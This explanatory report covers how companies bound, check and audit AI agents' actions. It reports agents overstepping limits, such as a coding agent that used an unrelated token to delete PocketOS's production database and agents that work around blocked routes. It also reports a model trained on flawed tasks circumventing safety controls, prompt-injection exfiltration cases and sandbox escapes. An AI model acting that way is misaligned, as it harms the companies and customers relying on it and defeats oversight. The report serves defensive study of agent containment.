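# How Companies Contain, Audit and Justify the Actions of AI Agents When No Control Is Fully Reliable

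## What do companies delegate to AI agents, and why does every safeguard sometimes fail?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and using software tools, with effects outside the conversation. Beyond answering a question about an unpaid bill, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the accounting system, find the bill and pay it. Companies use agents to write and run code, search internal documents, update customer records, send messages and, in some cases, spend money. They also use controls, which are measures that prevent, detect, limit or repair harmful actions, such as permission settings, automated checks, human approval, logs and backups. Each of these controls sometimes fails, so a company that deploys an agent has to decide how much remaining risk it will accept, and on what grounds.

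Most delegated work is still software development. Stein, in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), examined about 177,000 public agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute and found that it accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% to 65% of use. Most of these actions carry medium stakes, but financial transactions are growing fast. The figures are based on downloads of public tools, so they exclude tools that companies build privately.

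Large companies are adopting agents faster than smaller ones. In the survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of large companies scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller organisations stayed at 22%, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*. Many firms let agents retrieve information but not take actions, including 90% of retailers, 85% of construction firms and every wholesale firm, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026).

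### One invoice, from arrival to payment

Paying a supplier is a good example because almost every company does it and agents now handle parts of it. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes one such agent, built into the accounting product Business Central.

Suppose a stationery supplier emails a PDF invoice for $400. The agent monitors the mailbox, imports the attachment and passes it to text-recognition software, which extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the items. The agent then looks for the supplier in the company's records. If it cannot make a confident match, it stops and asks its supervisor, an employee, who may tell it to create a new supplier record. The new record is blocked at first, so nobody can process invoices against it until an employee unblocks it. In many companies, that happens only after someone has phoned the supplier's finance department to confirm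 the bank account. Once the invoice is matched to a supplier, the agent suggests how to book each line, based partly on past invoices, and writes a draft with its reasons beside the entries. The supervisor corrects or confirms the draft, and the agent turns it into a purchase invoice, ready for approval and posting.

Microsoft's agent does not make the payment, but other products do. Melio, a payments company, offers agents that log into a supplier's billing system, pay by the supplier's preferred method and send back the data that match the payment to the invoice. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) reports that Billtrust verifies the agent of another payments company, BILL, before admitting it to a supplier portal.

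The same loop drives each of these steps. A language model produces only text, so it needs software, called a harness, to act on its requests. The harness sends the model its instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to act through software, such as a search of the supplier records for the tax number on the invoice. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's context, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, stress that the model itself decides when to use a tool, which tool to use and what details to fill in.

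The company's settings limit this loop. Microsoft, for example, lets a customer define which employees may delegate tasks to the agent and which parts of the accounting software it can reach. Within those limits, the model chooses each step based on what is on the screen rather than following a hardcoded order. When the accounting software rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message and try a different one. Companies want this flexibility because conventional software halts at anything its developers did not foresee. The drawback is that no one has listed in advance everything the agent might do.

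### Why access to a payment system is not permission to pay

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent process the same invoices. The employee checks each invoice against the purchase order and the supplier record, and asks someone when a detail looks odd. The program applies fixed rules. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and adapts when information is missing.

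The employee, the program and the agent all reach the same result on a routine invoice. They act differently when a document-signing subscription needed to process invoices is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The program has no rule for renewals and stops. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it finish the invoices, and try to pay.

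An agent could commit the company to a contract renewal that nobody asked it to make and still pass every technical check. The vendor may be on the approved list, the amount may be under the limit, and the agent's credentials are valid. OpenAI's answer is to limit the agent's authority to the task it was given and require independent approval before any new commitment, so that ordinary invoices still go through without delay.

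Finance departments have long divided work among employees as a safeguard, so that the person who adds a supplier is not the one who releases the money. An agent can undo this separation without breaking any rule. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. If the agent handles a renewal alone, a colleague who would have questioned it never sees it.

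### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes an automated permission check for the company's coding agent and traces dangerous actions to four causes.

An overeager action, such as the subscription renewal, is a step taken to help with the task that goes beyond what the user authorised. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, gives a real and harmless case from Anthropic, where he is deputy head of security. An agent that helped staff respond to security incidents could read system logs, post in the company chat and draft documents. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any engineer arrived, so it messaged a second agent that could write code and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic has since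 made the practice routine. The agent's abilities grew while its permissions stayed the same, so a company cannot assume that an agent will continue to behave as it did in testing. Overeager actions are also hard to spot because nothing in the agent's reasoning is hostile.

In an honest mistake, the agent misunderstands what its action will affect. In one entry adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on shared machines. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. An invoice agent could make the same mistake with two suppliers whose names differ by a word.

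In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in content an agent reads divert it from its user's task. Outsiders write invoices, so a fraudulent one could contain instructions to replace a supplier's bank details. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a weakness that outsiders reported in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's working folder led the agent to upload other files from that folder to an account the attacker controlled.

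A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. For example, an invoice agent rewarded in training for emptying its queue might mark disputed bills as settled. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, but later findings make that less reassuring. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that an investigation by the company pointed to flawed training tasks, which may teach a model to put earning rewards ahead of the intended rules. Researchers deliberately trained a model on such tasks, and in simulations it was more prone to circumvent safety controls than the models Anthropic sells. The experiment shows one way misalignment could arise but does not estimate how often it does.

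All four causes concern cases where the person giving the instruction wants something legitimate. Anthropic's article on containment adds malicious or careless users as another source of risk. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the agent a harmful request disguised as routine setup work. Safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the user had typed the request.

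### Why each kind of check fails

A guardrail is an automated check on what an agent reads or is about to do. Many guardrails are language models that judge whether an action looks safe and whether the user wanted it. Hong and colleagues call these neural guardrails and argue that they can make a harmful action less likely but cannot rule it out, because their judgments are probabilistic.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its permission check, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed change to shared code), the agent moved to overwrite the code's history, and the check treated the remark as permission. A careful colleague might have hesitated over the same words. Designers must also choose what evidence such a check receives. Anthropic withholds the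 agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot use them to justify a bad decision, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain injected instructions. As a result, the check cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Stricter tuning would catch more harmful actions but also block more harmless ones.

An enforced limit is a rule that software outside the model applies regardless of the model's judgement. Hong and colleagues give the example of a shop whose refunds above $50 require approval. If the payment software enforces that rule, neither an email nor the model's own reasoning can get a $60 refund through without approval. If the rule appears only in the model's instructions, the model can break it. In one widely used test of airline service agents, the agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the ban existed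 only as text in the prompt.

Such limits can cover more than much of the research on agents assumes. Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements they analysed for three kinds of agent, mostly through simple checks, although a language model had written the requirements for one of the three. The rest are hard to translate into code. For example, an airline may tell its agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes common sense. A programmer could unlock the compensation tool only when the customer types the word "compensation". That rule would be predictable, but it would fail a customer who writes "I want my money back".

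A limit also checks only what someone thought to specify. Claude Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot run without them, so it also let through the stolen files, which went to the attacker's account on those servers. Similarly, a $1,000 payment cap blocks a $5,000 error but allows a $900 renewal that nobody wanted.

A human approver can judge whether a permitted action is wise, but their attention declines with each further request, and without technical training they may not understand the command they are approving. A log is useful only after the action, when it can help a company trace a payment but can't recover the money. After a successful prompt injection, the log may not even raise suspicion because, as Anthropic points out, it contains only an authorised call that succeeded.

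Because these weaknesses differ, companies combine controls. OpenAI advises never relying on a model's review alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically. Combining controls lowers the chance of harm but does not eliminate it, and it helps less when several controls miss the same problem, as with the employee who had been tricked into making the request.

### Residual risk and three questions about it

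Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that remain after a company has applied its controls. An agent that occasionally books stationery to the wrong account may err as often as one that occasionally changes a supplier's bank details, but the second leaves the company far more exposed. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards make a failure less likely, while wider access increases the blast radius, which is the harm an agent could still do with all enforced limits working. Anthropic says that by May 2026 it routinely gave its model enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

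Clinton argues that a security team should aim for risk that is "legible and bounded", because a team that waits for zero risk will wait forever. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when other companies accept this view. Even so, he is right that when a security team refuses every request, some employees connect agents anyway, and nobody monitors them.

A company that accepts some risk still has to ask whether it can bound the harm, reconstruct the action and defend the decision to deploy. For the invoice agent, the possible harm depends on the largest payment or commitment it can complete before someone else has to decide. To reconstruct the action, the company needs a record that connects the payment to a person, a task and a permission. An executive might ask, in OpenAI's words, "under whose authority did the agent perform this work?" The company remains responsible for the outcome of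 deploying the agent, and Clinton adds that only people with the authority to accept a risk can accept it on the company's behalf. They need evidence about more than the model. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for qualifying agents for professional work, evaluates the agent together with its human reviewers, against the reliability that a particular workflow requires and the cost of reaching it.

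A company can answer one of these questions well and still have no good answer to the others. A company with a strict payment cap and poor records will lose little on any one mistaken payment but may never learn why it happened. Another may be able to trace every step that led its agent to sign a ruinous contract, yet have no good reason for having let an agent sign contracts.

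## How do permission limits bound the harm an agent can do?

Permission limits fix in advance what an agent can access, whatever the model infers while it works. They follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The principle is much older than AI agents, but agents make it harder to apply because they choose their own steps. A company therefore has to consider the worst an agent could do as well as what the task requires.

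### Measuring the worst an agent can do

OpenAI's August 2026 guide defines three terms. An agent's reachable surface is everything it could read, change or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm that enforced limits leave possible, which this report earlier called the blast radius. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can bring about before anyone else has to make a decision.

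Suppose the invoice agent can read the finance mailbox and supplier records, draft replies, and pay suppliers already on file. The company caps payments at $1,000 each and $5,000 a day. An employee must approve new suppliers, changed bank details and outgoing messages. The reachable surface is wide because it includes every email in the mailbox and every supplier's bank account. The effective blast radius is smaller because the agent cannot send money to a stranger, though it can still pay the wrong supplier or pay a bill twice.

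A daily spending cap of $5,000 limits the total loss to $5,000 only if someone reviews the account before the cap resets. If the cap resets automatically at midnight, the agent could misspend $25,000 in a five-day week without anyone having to review the account.

Financial losses are easier to bound than the harm from disclosing data. OpenAI considers an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply. The approver can stop a message, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may disclose them by another permitted route. The company can't undo a disclosure, whereas it can sometimes recover a payment.

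### From a request to a short-lived credential

A credential is data, such as a password or a token, that a system accepts as proof of identity. The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use an employee's credential. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and its actions are recorded under the employee's name.

OpenAI recommends several steps between giving an agent a task and giving it access to a system. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay one supplier's March invoices. The agent runs under its own identity, separate from the clerk's. The company's identity system creates a task token that links the job to the clerk, the running agent and a permitted purpose. This token does not give access to the payment system, so the harness exchanges it for a short-lived credential that works for only one system and one kind of action. When the payment request arrives, the payment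 system independently checks who is acting, on whose behalf, and whether the payment falls within the task.

A separate service can store the underlying keys so they never enter the text the model reads. Credentials that expire quickly limit how long anyone can use a leaked one, but the company must still be able to revoke active ones during an incident.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that manage servers through Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The exchanged token names both the user and the agent, and a tool allows only what both of them may do. A clerk who isn't allowed to issue refunds therefore can't get around the restriction by asking an agent that is. This prevents what security engineers call the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them on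 behalf of someone who lacks them.

The check at the affected system matters most because it still works when the earlier steps have failed. In Podala Narasimha's example, Kubernetes itself rejects any agent's request to delete a running service, even if the agent has used a stolen token to bypass the usual gateway. However, the rule applies only to requests that carry an agent's identity, so it would not stop an agent using a person's token.

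### Sandboxes, destinations and caps

Credentials limit what other systems will do for an agent. A sandbox limits what the agent's commands and code can do to the machine they run on, by confining them to certain files, processes and connections. OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself provide this isolation.

Sandboxes differ in strength. A container gives a program its own files but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. Podala Narasimha recommends stronger separation for code written by an agent, with gVisor and Kata Containers as two options. gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the code and the host, which slows programs that call on the operating system often. Kata Containers runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. In either case, the sandbox should hold no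 credentials, and the company should discard it after each session so that nothing passes from one user's work to the next.

Network limits work best as a short list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked. Podala Narasimha's example agent can reach only the model, the gateway to its tools, and the service that looks up network addresses. The list must be kept current. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes how Salesforce left a domain on its list of trusted sites after the domain's registration had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and showed that customer data could be sent to it.

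Spending caps limit how much an agent can use in total, and rate caps limit how fast it can act. Both help when an agent is stuck in a loop, such as repeatedly restarting a service to try to fix it, but neither helps much when a single action does all the damage. Willison advises giving coding agents credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief who obtains one gains little.

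### Why tools need review in combination

A company may have good reasons to approve an email reader, a customer database and a web browser individually, but giving an agent all three can let an outsider steal data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. A model receives everything as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. An outsider who can get text in front of the agent can therefore instruct it to send them private data. Any tool that can make a web request can carry that data out, so the outward channel may be easy to overlook.

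Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this observation into a design rule, crediting Willison and a similar policy for the Chromium browser. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's version because it covers agents that alter or destroy things as well as those that leak data. In Meta's example of an assistant that manages a mailbox, the developer can let it read only mail from trusted senders, run it where there is no private data, or have a person approve messages to unfamiliar recipients.

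The invoice agent breaks the rule because it reads documents written by outsiders, sees bank details and makes payments. One remedy is to split the job between two sessions. The first reads the PDF and outputs only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The second, which never receives the PDF, prepares the payment. A fraudulent invoice could still lead to a false amount, but instructions hidden in it could no longer reach the second session.

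Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram of the rule labeled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, although that combination can do harm even without private data. In its article, Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

Of the properties Willison listed, the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent useless. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound network requests. Injected instructions can still distort an answer, but an attacker has fewer ways to use them to extract data. OpenAI's head of security said the setting was not for everyone, because it disables some functions.

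Approval of a combination can also go out of date, because an update may give a read-only connector write access. OpenAI therefore advises blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blaming both the coding tool and Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

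The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole account. The agent sent one request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

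When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule in its instructions against destructive commands. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. However, Crane confirms that both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, but these were text in a prompt and nothing enforced them.

Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, so those disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old, and he restored it. On Saturday morning renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

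Later reports differ on when the deletion happened and how much data was lost. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates it to Saturday 25 April. Crane's post from that Saturday says it happened "yesterday afternoon", and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives Friday 24 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". That matches what Crane knew on Saturday, but Railway recovered the database on Sunday, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

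Railway also kept copies at another site in case of disaster. According to Leib, both sides say the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in contact. By then, PocketOS had gone more than 30 hours without knowing whether recovery was possible. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so a customer could not see that anything had survived.

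Each step had a limit that would have stopped it.

| What happened | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox containing only the task's files, with credentials in a separate store |
| A token made for domain changes could delete storage | A credential valid only for domain changes |
| Work in staging reached production | A credential valid only for staging |
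| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay before deletion, or approval from a person |
| The backups went with the volume | A copy in a separate account that the token could not reach |

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, though Railway's design did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped, however. According to Railway's developer guide, *Public API*, customers can create tokens in the dashboard that cover the whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project. The guide describes none that permits domain changes but forbids deletions. If Crane needed to change the live service's domains, a token for the production environment would have let him do so, but it would presumably also have let the agent delete the production volume.

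A rate cap would have made no difference, because the agent needed only one request and Railway allows customers on its professional plan 10,000 an hour. The Rule of Two would not have helped either. It allows an agent to have both sensitive access and the power to change things as long as the agent takes no untrusted input, and in this case no outsider had planted any instructions.

The most useful missing limit was a delay before deletion, because a delay does not depend on anyone foreseeing what the agent will do. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) had announced a 48-hour period in which customers could undo a deletion, but it applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, and the API still deleted immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that the delay now covered the API too. Abdelwahab says the company now also delays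 deletion of the backups. On 15 May Railway added an option to restore a database to a chosen moment.

Keeping the backups in the same place as the data remains a weakness. Before the incident, a customer called tlonny had worried on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, about accidentally wiping a production volume and finding the backups gone too. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, also from Railway, says that only a copy exported elsewhere survives the deletion of a volume or project, and advises customers to practise restoring it.

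### What tight limits cost

Limits like these can also hinder an agent's legitimate work, which gives companies a reason not to apply them all. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for coding agents. It tested 12 models, each paired with a fixed harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each pair attempted each task three times under each of three policies. The first imposed no restrictions, the second removed only administrator rights, and the third also made most of the file system read-only and blocked all internet destinations except those on a fixed list. The operating system enforced the rules, and nobody told the agents about them.

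Under the strictest policy, every pair completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell only 7.1 points, but its cost rose 167%. A company that chooses a model by its scores in unrestricted tests may therefore choose the wrong one for its own systems.

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something the policy forbade. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents seldom gave up early. In about 59% of the additional failures they ran out of time, and in 37% they produced wrong solutions.

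To find the source of the added cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran one model 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strict policy. Under the strict policy, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Almost all of the increase came from workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and either built the missing software itself or found substitute data.

That persistence affects security, which the benchmark did not test. An agent that meets a barrier will often look for another way to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent did, so a company should expect it to try any route left open. Telling the agent what the policy forbids and how to request an exception might prevent some of the wasted effort.

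Before deploying anything, companies can predict much of the drop in task success that permission limits will cause. Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task's standard solution still worked under the strict policy. On tasks where it did, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. It fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where the standard solution no longer worked but another route existed. A company could likewise test its own known procedures under a proposed policy and adjust the policy where routine work breaks.

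These results come from one benchmark and three attempts per task, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark measures only the drawbacks of restrictions, not how much harm they would prevent.

### What permission limits leave open

Permission limits usually control which kinds of action an agent can take, but the harm often depends on the details of the action. Podala Narasimha points out that Kubernetes's ordinary permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a service are running, but cannot stop it from choosing zero, which would shut the service down. A second rule can reject zero, but someone has to think of that rule and of one for every other harmful value. Similarly, an agent allowed to update prices can enter the wrong price for every product in a shop without exceeding its permissions.

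Policies can also conflict. Railway delayed a deletion made through its dashboard but not the same deletion made through its API, and the agent used the API. In other cases, a privacy rule may require a company to erase a former customer's details while an accounting rule requires it to keep the invoices that contain them. Software can enforce either rule, but a person has to decide which prevails before an agent acts on one of them.

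Finally, the software that enforces the limits can have flaws. Podala Narasimha's design assumes that the agent is hostile, but it still relies on the kernel, the gateway, the policy software and the identity system, and the paper reports no measurements of how well the design works. In the summer of 2026, agents under test at AI laboratories escaped their sandboxes. That August, Willison wrote about how good the leading models had become at getting through firewalls, and concluded that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm if misused. For a coding agent, that means keeping production credentials and customer data off its machine, so that an escape from the sandbox exposes little of value.

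## How often do automated guardrails stop a harmful action?

Permission limits restrict what an agent can access, but the agent can still take a permitted action that the user didn't want. Many companies use a guardrail to check for this just before each action.

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Suppose an invoice agent attempts 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and its guardrail has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The guardrail stops 18 harmful actions and lets two through, but it also blocks about 100 harmless ones. Most of the actions it blocks are harmless, even though it seldom errs, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

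A guardrail's miss rate is of little use without its false-alarm rate, and vice versa, because a guardrail could get a miss rate of zero by blocking every action or a false-alarm rate of zero by blocking none.

### How Claude Code's auto mode judges an action

Anthropic has described one guardrail, auto mode, in unusual detail. It is the automated permission check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and it decides whether to allow actions that a user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan. A company may therefore already depend on auto mode if its administrators have not chosen another setting.

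Auto mode's first check is a probe that scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the model. If the content looks like a prompt injection, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

Auto mode then checks what the agent is about to do, and treats three tiers of action differently:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user's settings specifically allow.
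- Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps a project's earlier versions.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the action.

Auto mode suspends user settings that let the agent run any code, because those settings would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

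The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code, and bypassing review. A company can add its own rules and list the services it trusts. By default, only the code repository the user is working in is trusted. The classifier is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission to act.

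The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. It did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and results. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter outputs yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model receives the same material again and reasons before it responds. Auto mode blocks the action only if the second stage also flags it.

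When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the refusal, so after a false alarm it usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

### Why the slower judgement raises the miss rate

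Anthropic measured the fast filter alone and then both stages together, on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower judgement sees only the actions that the filter has flagged. It can release an action, but it cannot catch one that the filter has already let through. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-alarm rate and only raise the miss rate. If the filter misses a share *m* of harmful actions, and the slower judgement releases a share *r* of the harmful ones that the filter flagged, the combined miss rate is

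*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

For the real overeager actions, *m* is 6.6% and the combined rate is 17%, so *r* is about 11%, meaning that the slower judgement released about one in nine of the harmful actions the filter had caught. It also released about 95% of the harmless calls the filter had flagged, which spared users about 810 false alarms per 10,000 calls. That is probably a good trade-off for most developers, because someone whose agent was blocked on one call in twelve would be tempted to switch the check off.

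The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work, but it is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every action.

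### A harder test gives a much higher miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions. The benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 everyday system administration requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Some requests name the exact target, while others are vague, such as a remark that some old jobs "could use attention". An answer key lists what the agent may act on in each case, and the forbidden targets sit beside the permitted ones under similar names.

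The researchers ran Claude Code on these requests in isolated test environments and examined 253 actions that changed something. A language model labelled 142 of these actions unauthorised and 111 authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unauthorised actions and blocked 22 (about 20%) of the authorised ones. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode let these edits through without review because the files were inside the project folder, and 51 of the edits were unauthorised. Version control protects source code well, but it gives little protection to a file whose contents take effect immediately. A company can close this gap by keeping operational records outside the agent's project folder.

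The classifier also performed badly on the actions it did check. It missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones. It was stricter with riskier requests, those concerning production systems or other shared resources, but the main effect was to block more legitimate work. Counting all actions, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75% for these requests, while the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 29.7% with no permission check.

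Anthropic's 17% and this 81% can both be correct, because a miss rate is an average over whatever harmful actions a test happens to contain. In AmPermBench, 36% of the unauthorised actions were file edits, all of them missed, and the other 64% went to the classifier, which missed 70.3%:

0.36 × 100% + 0.64 × 70.3% ≈ 81%.

The same guardrail would have scored 70.3% if the test had included no file edits. The two studies also tested different kinds of overreach. Anthropic's sample consists of actions that seemed wrong to someone. In AmPermBench, a permitted command and a forbidden one may be almost identical, differing only in whose job they cancel. Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict Anthropic's. A company whose staff give short, vague instructions in crowded shared systems should expect results closer to those from AmPermBench.

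### Newer versions and stronger models

Both the agent and its classifier have changed since that test in the spring. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 requests on a newer version of Claude Code and on two rivals with similar checks, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). Codex's blocked 6 of 84 (7%) and 12 of 116 (10%), and Qwen Code's blocked 7 of 35 (20%) and 15 of 49 (31%). None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

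These counts are a poor guide to which product is safest, because each check judged only its own agent's actions and Claude Code's agent proposed far fewer bad ones. They also don't prove that Claude Code's classifier has improved since the spring, because its results vary from run to run. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions to it again, it missed 10 one time and 16 another.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but Opus 5.5 refused to answer every time the classifier asked for its slower judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Stronger models from OpenAI and Qwen missed slightly more than the default models.

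A command may do more than the user or the agent expects, even when the user asked for exactly that command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that auto mode allowed. In one, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, and the tool also overwrote some of the source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approving model a short report of what changed. In both cases, the report gave the approver enough evidence to block the command, and the agent then found a safe way to finish. The method cost about $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without the report.

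### Tests with deliberate attacks

AmPermBench contains no attackers. Anthropic arranged two outside tests that did, and reported both in August 2026.

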